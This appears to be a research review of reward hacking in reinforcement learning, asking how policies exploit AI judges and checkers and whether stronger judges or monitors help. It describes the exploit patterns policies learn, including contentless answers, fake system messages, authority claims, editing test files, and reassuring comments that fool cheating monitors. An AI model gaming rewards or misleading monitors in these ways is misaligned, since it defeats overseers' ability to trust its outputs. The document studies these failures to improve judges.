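The choice of baseline caused another failure. Comparing each step with the average step in other answers penalized solutions with many steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one huge step. The most effective remedy was to provide known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training then stayed stable, and the best checkpoint scored 53.3%. The scorer here was a fairly small model. A leading model used as a coach would probably reject "Happy Birthday" as a solution, but it would not detect that an algorithm was summing its scores unless somebody told it.

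### Can a policy exploit any fixed judge?

Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that, without added safeguards, strong optimisation will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. As direct evidence, they report that a single policy learned to exploit the judge in every setup they tried. All of those setups used competition mathematics and judges weaker than the trained policy, so they provide little evidence about very capable judges. Extending the claim to any judge, however intelligent, needs support from theory.

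*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a scorer *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the score but lower the true value. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans for an owner who values three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it is worth less to the owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms scores higher than a set the owner values more, even though the scorer ignores the kitchen.

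That second scorer is safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. A robot that can act at random could clean the attic on half of all days and earn an average of half a point a day. Cleaning the kitchen every day would earn nothing, even though it cleans twice as many rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can use any mixture of actions, a scorer is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two rates every policy equally. The result is relevant to language models because they choose their words at random, and no realistic judge of open-ended work will match the true goal exactly.

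But the theorem only addresses whether a bad move exists, and training may never lead the policy to make it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative for this reason. The definition also treats all imperfect scorers alike, so it can't show that a better judge is safer than a poor one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when training leaves the policy worse than at the start. Suppose the robot begins by cleaning each room half the time, an average of 1.5 rooms a day. If it learns to maximise its points for the attic and the bedroom, it will clean at least two rooms a day. The scorer is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but training on it has still improved the robot.

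Some flawed judges are not exploitable even under the strict definition. If a judge's errors are purely random, a policy that answers a share c of questions correctly gets an average score of p + Jc. When J is above zero, this score always rises with accuracy, so the judge ranks every policy correctly. The hypothesis can therefore apply only to judges with systematic errors. That probably includes every real judge, but it means the thing to examine is the kind of error a judge makes rather than its intelligence.

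The policy must also be able to write answers that exploit the flaw. Rad and colleagues' equations show that training can't increase the probability of an answer that starts at zero. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has the same effect in a short run. If a policy writes a certain exploit once in ten million answers, it will almost certainly not write it in the 76,800 answers of a run in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, so the judge will have no chance to reward it.

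However, training can change which of the judge's flaws a policy can reach. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, none of the answers marked correct were highly repetitive for the first 360 steps. At step 361 a few were, and training collapsed within five updates. A more capable policy may also reach flaws that a weaker one can't. Gupta and Joshi report that some policies fail to exploit a judge because they are too weak to produce the pattern that fools it.

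A longer run can make a very rare exploit matter too. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, with the penalty's strength set by β. According to a formula that Rad and colleagues derive, the policy that best balances score against penalty gives each answer its starting probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.01, the value Li and colleagues use, an exploit that starts at one in ten million answers and scores 0.1 higher than the policy's other answers would end up in about 0.2% of answers. If it scored 0.2 higher, it would end up in about 98%.

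Training would eventually lead to the ideal policy, but a run of a few hundred steps would stop before reaching it. The same flaw could dominate the ideal policy and never appear in practice, so Kenton and colleagues could be right about unlimited training while a particular run remains safe. Their hypothesis is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how strong "strong optimisation" has to be. If a policy fails to exploit a judge, perhaps it needed more training. *Which Loopholes Get Found* makes the more testable prediction that a policy will first exploit the flawed pattern with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the starting policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

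## Experiments with planted flaws

Experimenters need to know the judge's flaws before training starts to test a prediction about which one a policy will exploit. In ordinary training they usually don't, and when a policy doesn't exploit a flaw, they can't tell whether it gained nothing from the flaw or never came across it. Some researchers therefore plant flaws, either by altering the judge so that it accepts any answer with a chosen feature, or by teaching the policy to produce answers that they already know the judge accepts.

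### Teaching the policy bad habits

Lyu, Zhao and Qin changed the policy when they tested the exposure prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found*. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge received the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched, but many judges also accept answers with no mathematical content. Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of such answers, 13 of them from a collection that Huang, Zeng and colleagues compiled in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). These include a lone punctuation mark, a string of random characters, a fake system message, and an opening phrase that introduces reasoning but is followed by none.

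The experimenters picked one example of each kind and had seven judges grade each example on 471 problems. xVerify, a small model built to check answers, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger general-purpose model, accepted the opening phrase on 86%.

On its own, the policy wrote contentless answers in only 19 of 174,760 samples. Lyu and colleagues therefore took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with contentless ones and fine-tuned the policy on the mixture. They made three starting policies this way. Each kind of contentless answer made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Rotating the percentages let them separate the effect of how often the policy wrote each kind from the effect of how highly the judge scored it.

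There were 36 main training runs. In 24 of them, four of the judges each graded all three starting policies on a set of hard problems and a set of easy ones. Nine more used the other three judges, on hard problems only. The last three were controls in which the policy had no planted habits.

### Which flaw the policy exploited first

Exposure is easiest to read as a count, the number of flawed answers that should earn a reward in the first training step:

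exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted

Suppose 2% of the policy's answers claim to be correct on the authority of some advanced method, and the judge accepts 61% of these. With 256 answers per step, the policy receives 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 rewards per step for authority claims. Suppose another 1% are empty proofs, which say that the result follows from known theorems but show no working, and the judge accepts 90% of these. The policy receives 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 rewards per step for them. The policy should exploit the authority claim first because it produces more rewards in total, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the empty proofs.

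Those acceptance rates come from a real judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Lyu and colleagues planted these two patterns at these doses in two extra runs. The policy wrote the empty proof less often than they intended, which lowered its exposure to about 1. In both runs, the policy exploited the authority claim first.

In the main experiment, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent flawed pattern in only 2.

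The 12 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they began from only three starting policies. The two extra runs belonged to a set of six that addressed this problem by giving each run its own starting policy. Each of the six had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The experimenters chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs. If each of the nine starting policies counts once, exposure predicted the right pattern for all nine, frequency for four and the false-positive rate for two.

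Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation was detected. By then, the pattern had typically earned a few hundred rewards. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rapidly became more frequent within 300 steps.

The false-positive rate is much better at the easier task of distinguishing the patterns a policy exploits from those it doesn't. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, the exploited pattern had the higher exposure 97.4% of the time and the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time. A developer who tests only the judge can therefore largely tell which flaws a policy will exploit, but may fix the wrong one first.

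Lyu and colleagues imitated that kind of fix in four further runs, which repeated earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited in the original run. The policy then exploited something else, only 10 steps later than in the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

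Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all the policy's answers to those problems. The authority claim won instead, with a 61% acceptance rate. It was 35 points above the average, while the predicted pattern was 4 points above, so each answer that used the authority claim moved the policy almost nine times as far. A score that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time, slightly better than plain exposure.

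### A more accurate judge with larger flaws

Huang and colleagues had made one of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, by fine-tuning another of the judges to check answers. On the policy's ordinary answers, half of them correct and half wrong, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and the opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%.

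On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from in only one. Both judges graded the same three starting policies, so the difference came from the judging. Fine-tuning may not fully explain it, because the judges also had different instructions and only the fine-tuned one was given the question.

A policy so rarely produces answers without content that a test on 1,000 of its ordinary answers will probably include none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.7% on this test and xVerify scored 98.5%, but the policy exploited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both of the two-pattern runs that used it and never exploited xVerify in any run.

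Better judges can still help. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model released in 2026, accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems but rejected nearly everything else. A later model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each of the 14 examples on at most 1.5% of problems. Its highest exposure would have been below 0.17, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it. Its low acceptance rates are a real improvement on a published list of flaws, but they are little evidence about flaws that aren't on the list, which the experiment's detectors would also have missed.

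### Hard problems, easy problems and second exploits

The 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge all used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. Another comparison used 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy set. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

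The judge's average acceptance rate explains much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An authority claim that works 61% of the time therefore beats the average only on hard problems. GRPO also gives each success a larger advantage when successes are rare, as they are on hard problems. But the mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not rule out its effect by training on sets from a single source.

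Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that starting training with easy problems can lead a policy to cheat sooner. They did 325 training runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes and recorded when half of a policy's attempts were cheating. That point came earlier with easy problems first than with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems bunched together late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the cheating.

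Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that cheats more before training doesn't necessarily reach the halfway point sooner. This is compatible with the exposure results, which rank the patterns within a single run. Timing is harder to compare between runs because it also depends on the order of problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and luck. A developer could use exposure to decide which flaw to fix first, but not to predict how many steps a new training set-up can safely run.

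Exposure also stops being a guide once the first exploit has spread. In the example of the authority claim and the empty proof, the judge at first accepts about a fifth of all answers, but it accepts both of these patterns much more often. As authority claims fill the output, the average acceptance rate climbs towards 61%. The empty proof, accepted 90% of the time, is still above that average and can keep spreading, while honest attempts at hard problems fall further below it. In one of the two runs with this pair, exploitation of the authority claim was detected at step 50 and of the empty proof at step 70, and the empty proof had replaced the authority claim by step 300. In the other run, the policy had stopped writing empty proofs by then, so the judge had none to reward.

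A second exploit appeared in six runs, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. The policy can therefore end up exploiting the judge's worst flaw even if it starts with a lesser one. Anyone who stops monitoring a run after finding the first exploit could miss this change.

### Planting flaws in the checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check this arithmetic perfectly, but they altered the program to make errors of a chosen kind. This let them compare random errors directly with errors that a policy can learn to trigger. The table shows how often two models answered new problems correctly after up to 500 training steps.

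| How the checker erred | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing a certain word of assent | 64.3% | 54.3% |
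| Accepted any answer naming a certain programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models lost 3 and 6 percentage points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and between 21.3 and 91.5 points when it accepted any answer containing a particular word. However, OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random, probably because slower learning leaves a model further behind when a run has a fixed length.

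The two trigger words had such different effects because only one of them substantially changed how the policy solved problems. The policy used the word of assent by putting it at the start of its answer and then solving the problem much as before. Soon nearly every answer passed, so all the advantages in a group were zero and learning stalled. To use the name of the programming language, the policy began writing code it could not run, followed by a made-up output. Training rewarded this and penalised real arithmetic.

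Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the policy's other answers to the same problems. They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with negative conditional advantage tended to die out.

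Two of the phrases had similar, slightly negative conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14. The checker accepted both every time, so their exposure depended only on frequency. One appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's answers, and after training on it, about 2% of the model's answers were correct. The other appeared in 5.9%, and the model reached 89% correct, about as good as with a perfect checker. This fits the pattern that Lyu and colleagues found. Rare phrases with positive conditional advantage are an exception. They spread despite low starting exposure, because they are common in correct answers and training makes those answers more likely.

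A checker that makes fewer errors can still train a worse model. The checker that accepted near misses originally accepted them both above and below the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept them on only one side, it made strictly fewer errors on any given set of answers, but both models ended up worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

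When the checker accepted the programming-language trigger only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy never exploited the flaw, and learning was only slightly slower than normal. A better judge only has to reject a flawed pattern often enough that honest work earns more reward.

Replacing the altered checker with a perfect one on every tenth step largely fixed the runs that had stalled. Preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger, which it had learned to combine with correct arithmetic.

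The main results held across three repetitions with different random choices and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the checker was a program with one simple flaw that applied to every problem, whereas an AI judge has many flaws, some of which will depend on the question.

### How often do policies find flaws unaided?

Planting flaws in a judge gives good evidence that the flaws cause exploitation. With the same judge and the same problems, the policy exploited the judge in all three runs after planting and in none of the three controls. Exploitation also rose with the dose, although the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the 24 runs with the four main judges, policies exploited none of the 112 patterns planted at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest.

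Planting flaws can't show how often policies reach such flaws without help, and in this experiment none did. Even if a judge had accepted every contentless answer the original policy wrote, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that policies exploited first. If the published relationship between exposure and timing held at that level, exploitation would occur at around 11,000 steps, but nobody has tested the relationship at such low exposures.

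Other policies discover exploits much sooner. Huang and colleagues planted nothing in their training runs. Their policy was larger, with 7 billion parameters, and the AI judge reviewed only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. With the fine-tuned judge, the rewards began to diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts, the gold measure, after about 450 steps. The policy had learned on its own to answer with lone symbols and gibberish. This didn't happen when the judge was the less accurate parent model. In the later experiment with planted flaws, the fine-tuned judge was again more vulnerable than its parent, which is some reason to think that planting speeds up a natural process rather than creating an artificial one.

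Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was too weak to exploit the parent's flaws. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) suspected another reason, rarity, in two of their eight set-ups with biased judges, where the policy never exploited the bias.

Models can also pick up bad habits by accident, from a share of bad examples close to that used in the experiments with planted flaws. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) set arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by finding the solution or by editing the file that tested it. They fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that had passed by cheating. Editing the test file is tampering, not judge exploitation, but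 a model could pick up either habit this way.

Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without those examples. Khalifa and colleagues then gave the examples to the other six. Two of these six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and hardly cheated, so the share of bad examples in the data isn't enough to predict how a given model will respond. How often the fine-tuned model produces the pattern is a better predictor, and *Which Loopholes Get Found* measured this with only 4,000 sampled answers per problem set, about 5% of the number in one training run.

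## Stronger judges on tasks with known answers

Experiments with planted flaws show which of a judge's errors a policy exploits first, but not how much a policy exploits an unaltered judge or how much a better judge helps. Experimenters can measure both on problems with known answers by counting the wrong answers the judge accepts as training goes on.

### Eight judges of grade-school mathematics

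*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Eight models served as judges in 12 pairings with the trained models, with two to four runs per pairing. The judge received a problem and the trained model's solution, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes".

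Some judges are more lenient than others, so Wang set a separate acceptance threshold for each pair, at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers above that threshold before training and F is the share later on, then

fooled share = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

A value of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and a value of 1 means it accepts all of them. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% later, so its fooled share was about (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16) = 0.37. The table gives the results for all seven judges of the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training.

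| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Fooled share | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
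| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower fooled share. The pattern was the same with the larger policy, where the fooled share was 0.97 under the 1.5B Qwen judge and 0.41 under the 7B one. Across families, judge size predicted the fooled share poorly. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had shares ranging from 0.37 to 0.85, and the 7B OLMo judge's share was no lower than the 3B Llama judge's.

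Even the best judge didn't measurably improve the policy. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pair. It stayed level under the 7B Qwen judge and collapsed under the weakest judges.

Wang also trained both policies with the same settings but graded them against known answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was probably due to their scoring. The smaller one gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no gain. Its training may have been too short to teach it much, regardless of the grading method.

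Accuracy looked better during training. Under the 7B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on training problems rose from 23% to 47%. But the policy picks its words partly at random during training, whereas Wang always took the most probable word on the held-out problems. When Wang compared the two methods on the same problems, most of the early improvement came from the randomly sampled answers becoming more like those built from the most probable words, which were hardly more accurate than before. The same happened early in training on known answers.

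Wang checked 220 of the accepted wrong answers, and nearly all were fluent attempts at the problem, unlike the lone symbols and empty openings in the planted-flaw experiments. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In one answer that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

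The evidence is mixed on whether the stronger judge left fewer of the same mistakes or subtler ones. Arithmetic slips made up a similar share of the answers from each judge (9 of 40 for the 7B Qwen judge, 12 of 40 for the 3B and 10 of 40 for the 1.5B), which suggests fewer of the same. But another test suggests that the mistakes did change. Wang had Llama-3.2-3B, which had played no part in those runs, judge the accepted wrong answers. Answers learned against the 1.5B judge hardly fooled it, with fooled shares of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The shares for answers learned against the 3B and 7B judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Errors that get past a better judge may be more likely to get past other judges too.

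Some of the 7B judge's apparent mistakes were errors in the gold measure, a program that looked for the final number in each answer and sometimes picked the wrong one, such as the 2 in "240 oysters in 2 hours". In a check of 300 answers marked wrong across six judge-policy pairs, 17 were correct. Twelve of those came from the 50 answers checked for one pair, the 7B Qwen judge with the larger policy. Correcting for this lowers that pair's fooled share from 0.41 to 0.37. As a judge's real errors become rarer, errors in the gold measure account for more of the apparent exploitation.

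### The judge's ability, or its lead over the policy?

Wang designed the experiment to test whether a judge's resistance to exploitation depends on its ability (the *judge account*) or on its ability relative to the policy's (the *gap account*). A judge that is good enough today would stay good enough under the judge account, but would need replacing as policies improve under the gap account. In line with the gap account, Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". But their finding that policies exploit a weakened judge sooner fits both accounts, because weakening a judge lowers both its ability and its lead over the policy.

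Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead over the policy was

lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

The 3B Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 and the smaller policy had an accuracy of 0.33, so the judge's lead was 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The 7B Qwen judge had a higher AUC, 0.873, but its lead over the larger policy was only 1.49 because that policy was better at the problems. Under the gap account, the 3B judge should therefore have taken at least as long to be fooled as the 7B judge. Instead, its fooled share reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. A second comparison, also planned in advance, gave a result in the same direction.

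Over all 12 pairs, the final fooled share had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead. The data can't formally distinguish the two correlations, because the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00, though the stronger correlation with AUC appears to support the judge account.

This is because the lead is the logit of the AUC minus a number that depends only on the policy, and the experiment used only two policies. Ranking the judges by AUC or by lead therefore gives the same order within the seven pairs with the smaller policy, and within the five pairs with the larger one. The only evidence that could separate the accounts comes from comparing the two policies, and changing that would require more policies rather than more judges.

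Comparing the two policies under the same judge gave mixed results. The gap account predicts that the more capable policy will exploit a given judge sooner. Under the 7B Qwen judge, the more capable policy reached a fooled share of 0.5 sooner, but there was no clear difference in how soon the two reached 0.3. Under the 3B judge, it took slightly longer to reach 0.3.

Wang's experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which are the gap account's main concern. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it was only slightly less accurate, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. Its fooled share was 0.98, but the 1.5B judge's was already 0.97 with the same policy, so a weaker judge could not have done much worse.

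*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) contains another result that counts against a simple version of the gap account. With a 30B judge and harder mathematics, a 7B policy still exploited the judge, but relied on this less than a 0.5B policy did. A policy that can solve more problems has more opportunities to earn the reward with correct answers.

### Wrong answers that fool other judges

A developer who finds that a policy has exploited one judge might switch to a stronger judge or use several. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested both options on GSM8K. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself. Training used direct preference optimisation, which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected one without calculating advantages. Zhou used the correct answers only as the gold measure, which the paper calls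 a *hidden anchor*.

Zhou also stopped the policy from reasoning at length before answering, to keep its accuracy low and leave plenty of errors for the judge to catch. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy barely widened.

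Zhou then had other models grade the same answers. The table shows the results from one run, including Youden's index J, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
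| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Training against the 4B judge more than halved the 14B judge's J, though the 14B judge was still the best at telling right answers from wrong ones, as it had been before. The strict panel of three accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over three runs. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%. Llama alone accepted 57%, so the other two judges caught almost none of the wrong answers it missed.

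Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by the 14B judge, which was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

The policy's accuracy limits how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can get. Acceptance can't exceed 100%, so the gap for a policy with 20% accuracy can be at most 80 points, and Zhou observed 74. When Zhou let the policy reason first, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The gap was smaller because the policy gave fewer wrong answers, not because the judge had become reliable. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

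The outcome also depends on chance. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose substantially in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

### A judge that could have solved the problem

Zhou's 4B judge could solve 93% of these problems when it worked them out itself. It was far more capable than the policy it was grading, which answered without reasoning. But the judge did not use this advantage when grading, and it accepted nine in ten of the policy's wrong answers.

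Telling the judge to recompute the answer before scoring did little, and the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That share fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could see throughout. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only a match. When this version was used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented exploitation but did little to improve the policy.

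The judge compares each attempt with its own solution, so this method only works if the judge's solutions are mostly right. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 attempts at each one. Committing to its own solution first cut the gap between an 8B judge's acceptance rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points, but the gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that can be checked for a match, so in its present form it can't be used for essays and most open-ended work.

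### Penalising cheating on coding tasks

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a judge to look for cheating and reduced the policy's reward whenever the judge reported any. The policy, Qwen3-4B, wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, but a loophole let it replace the tests with its own. Replacing the tests is tampering, and doing so in ways the judge misses is also judge exploitation. The experimenters knew which programs actually replaced the tests and which passed the original ones.

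Without a judge, the policy ended up cheating in all ten runs. When Qwen3 235B, a model nearly 60 times the policy's size, was the judge, the policy still ended up cheating in most of its ten runs. Before training, that judge had classified 86% of a test set correctly.

To test whether 86% accuracy was too low, Wong and colleagues simulated judges that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. They did this by flipping true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. The 90% and 70% judges prevented cheating and improved the policy's programs at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

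How accurate the judge must be depends on the rewards. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the judge flagged it. Under a judge with 90% accuracy, a successful cheat earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt that solves the problem 35% of the time earns more, 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Under a judge with 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and honesty 0.65. The two earn the same when the judge is about 83% accurate. That threshold rises to 90% if honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, so harder problems need a more accurate judge.

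However, the accuracy figures don't show an important difference between the real and simulated judges. Wong and colleagues had set the real judge to make few false accusations, and on the test set it flagged 67% of cheats and 3.5% of honest programs. That gives 1.48 for cheating and 1.45 for honesty, which made the two roughly equal before the policy learned anything about the judge. The simulated 90% judge caught far more cheats from the start, so its better results don't prove much about random errors. The 70% judge is a more useful comparison because, by the same arithmetic, it made cheating much more attractive than the real judge did, yet the results were no worse. The most likely reason is that the real judge got worse as the policy adapted to it. Cheating programs in these runs more often came with reassuring explanations, which tended to mislead the judge.

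Wong and colleagues then compared four large judges. Their accuracy before training was 85.2% for GLM 5.1, 85.7% for Qwen3 235B, 87.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 92.3% for Kimi K2.5. GLM 5.1 was the least accurate at the start, but policies trained with it solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. In general, judges that scored higher on a broad index of AI capability lost less accuracy during training. Four judges on one task is a small sample, and the researchers call for more testing.

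Letting the judge reason before it scored didn't reliably help. By the end of training, it had made Qwen3 235B more accurate and GLM 5.1 less accurate, apparently because reasoning made GLM 5.1 more likely to accept comments that justified the cheating.

As in Zhou's experiment, what the policy learned against one judge also worked on others. In three runs with Qwen3 235B, the accuracy of the judge the policy trained against fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges, which it had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same programs.

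Even perfect detection can fail if developers define cheating too narrowly. In one set-up, Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every cheating program from training, but four of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The labels covered only programs that both replaced the tests and failed the original ones. Correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in training and earned reward, so replacing tests still became more common.

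### How far a better judge helps

Better judges generally reduced exploitation in these experiments, but no ordinary judge stopped it completely. The evidence is mixed on whether a developer can identify the better judge in advance. AUC before training predicted the final fooled share fairly well in Wang's experiments, but accuracy before training was not a good predictor in Wong and colleagues'. Zhou found a particularly bad case among Qwen3 models that judged their own answers. The 8B model was the strictest at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers, and the most lenient after training, accepting 93%.

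The results may disagree partly because the studies compared different ranges of judges. Wang's had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89, while the accuracies of Wong and colleagues' four judges were within about 7 points of one another. A test before training may distinguish poor judges from good ones but fail to rank the good ones. This fits Gupta and Joshi's finding that judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But the test can mislead even about large differences if the judge was fine-tuned specifically to check answers, as Huang and colleagues found with theirs. Wang's judges had no such training.

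An AI judge can also be harmless when its task is narrow. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4B policies to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. A program could work out which facts had determined the decision. One flawed scorer rewarded explanations that cited enough facts but didn't penalise irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. Its reward reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. An AI judge used to identify which facts an explanation cited caused no such decline, and its mistakes rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher.

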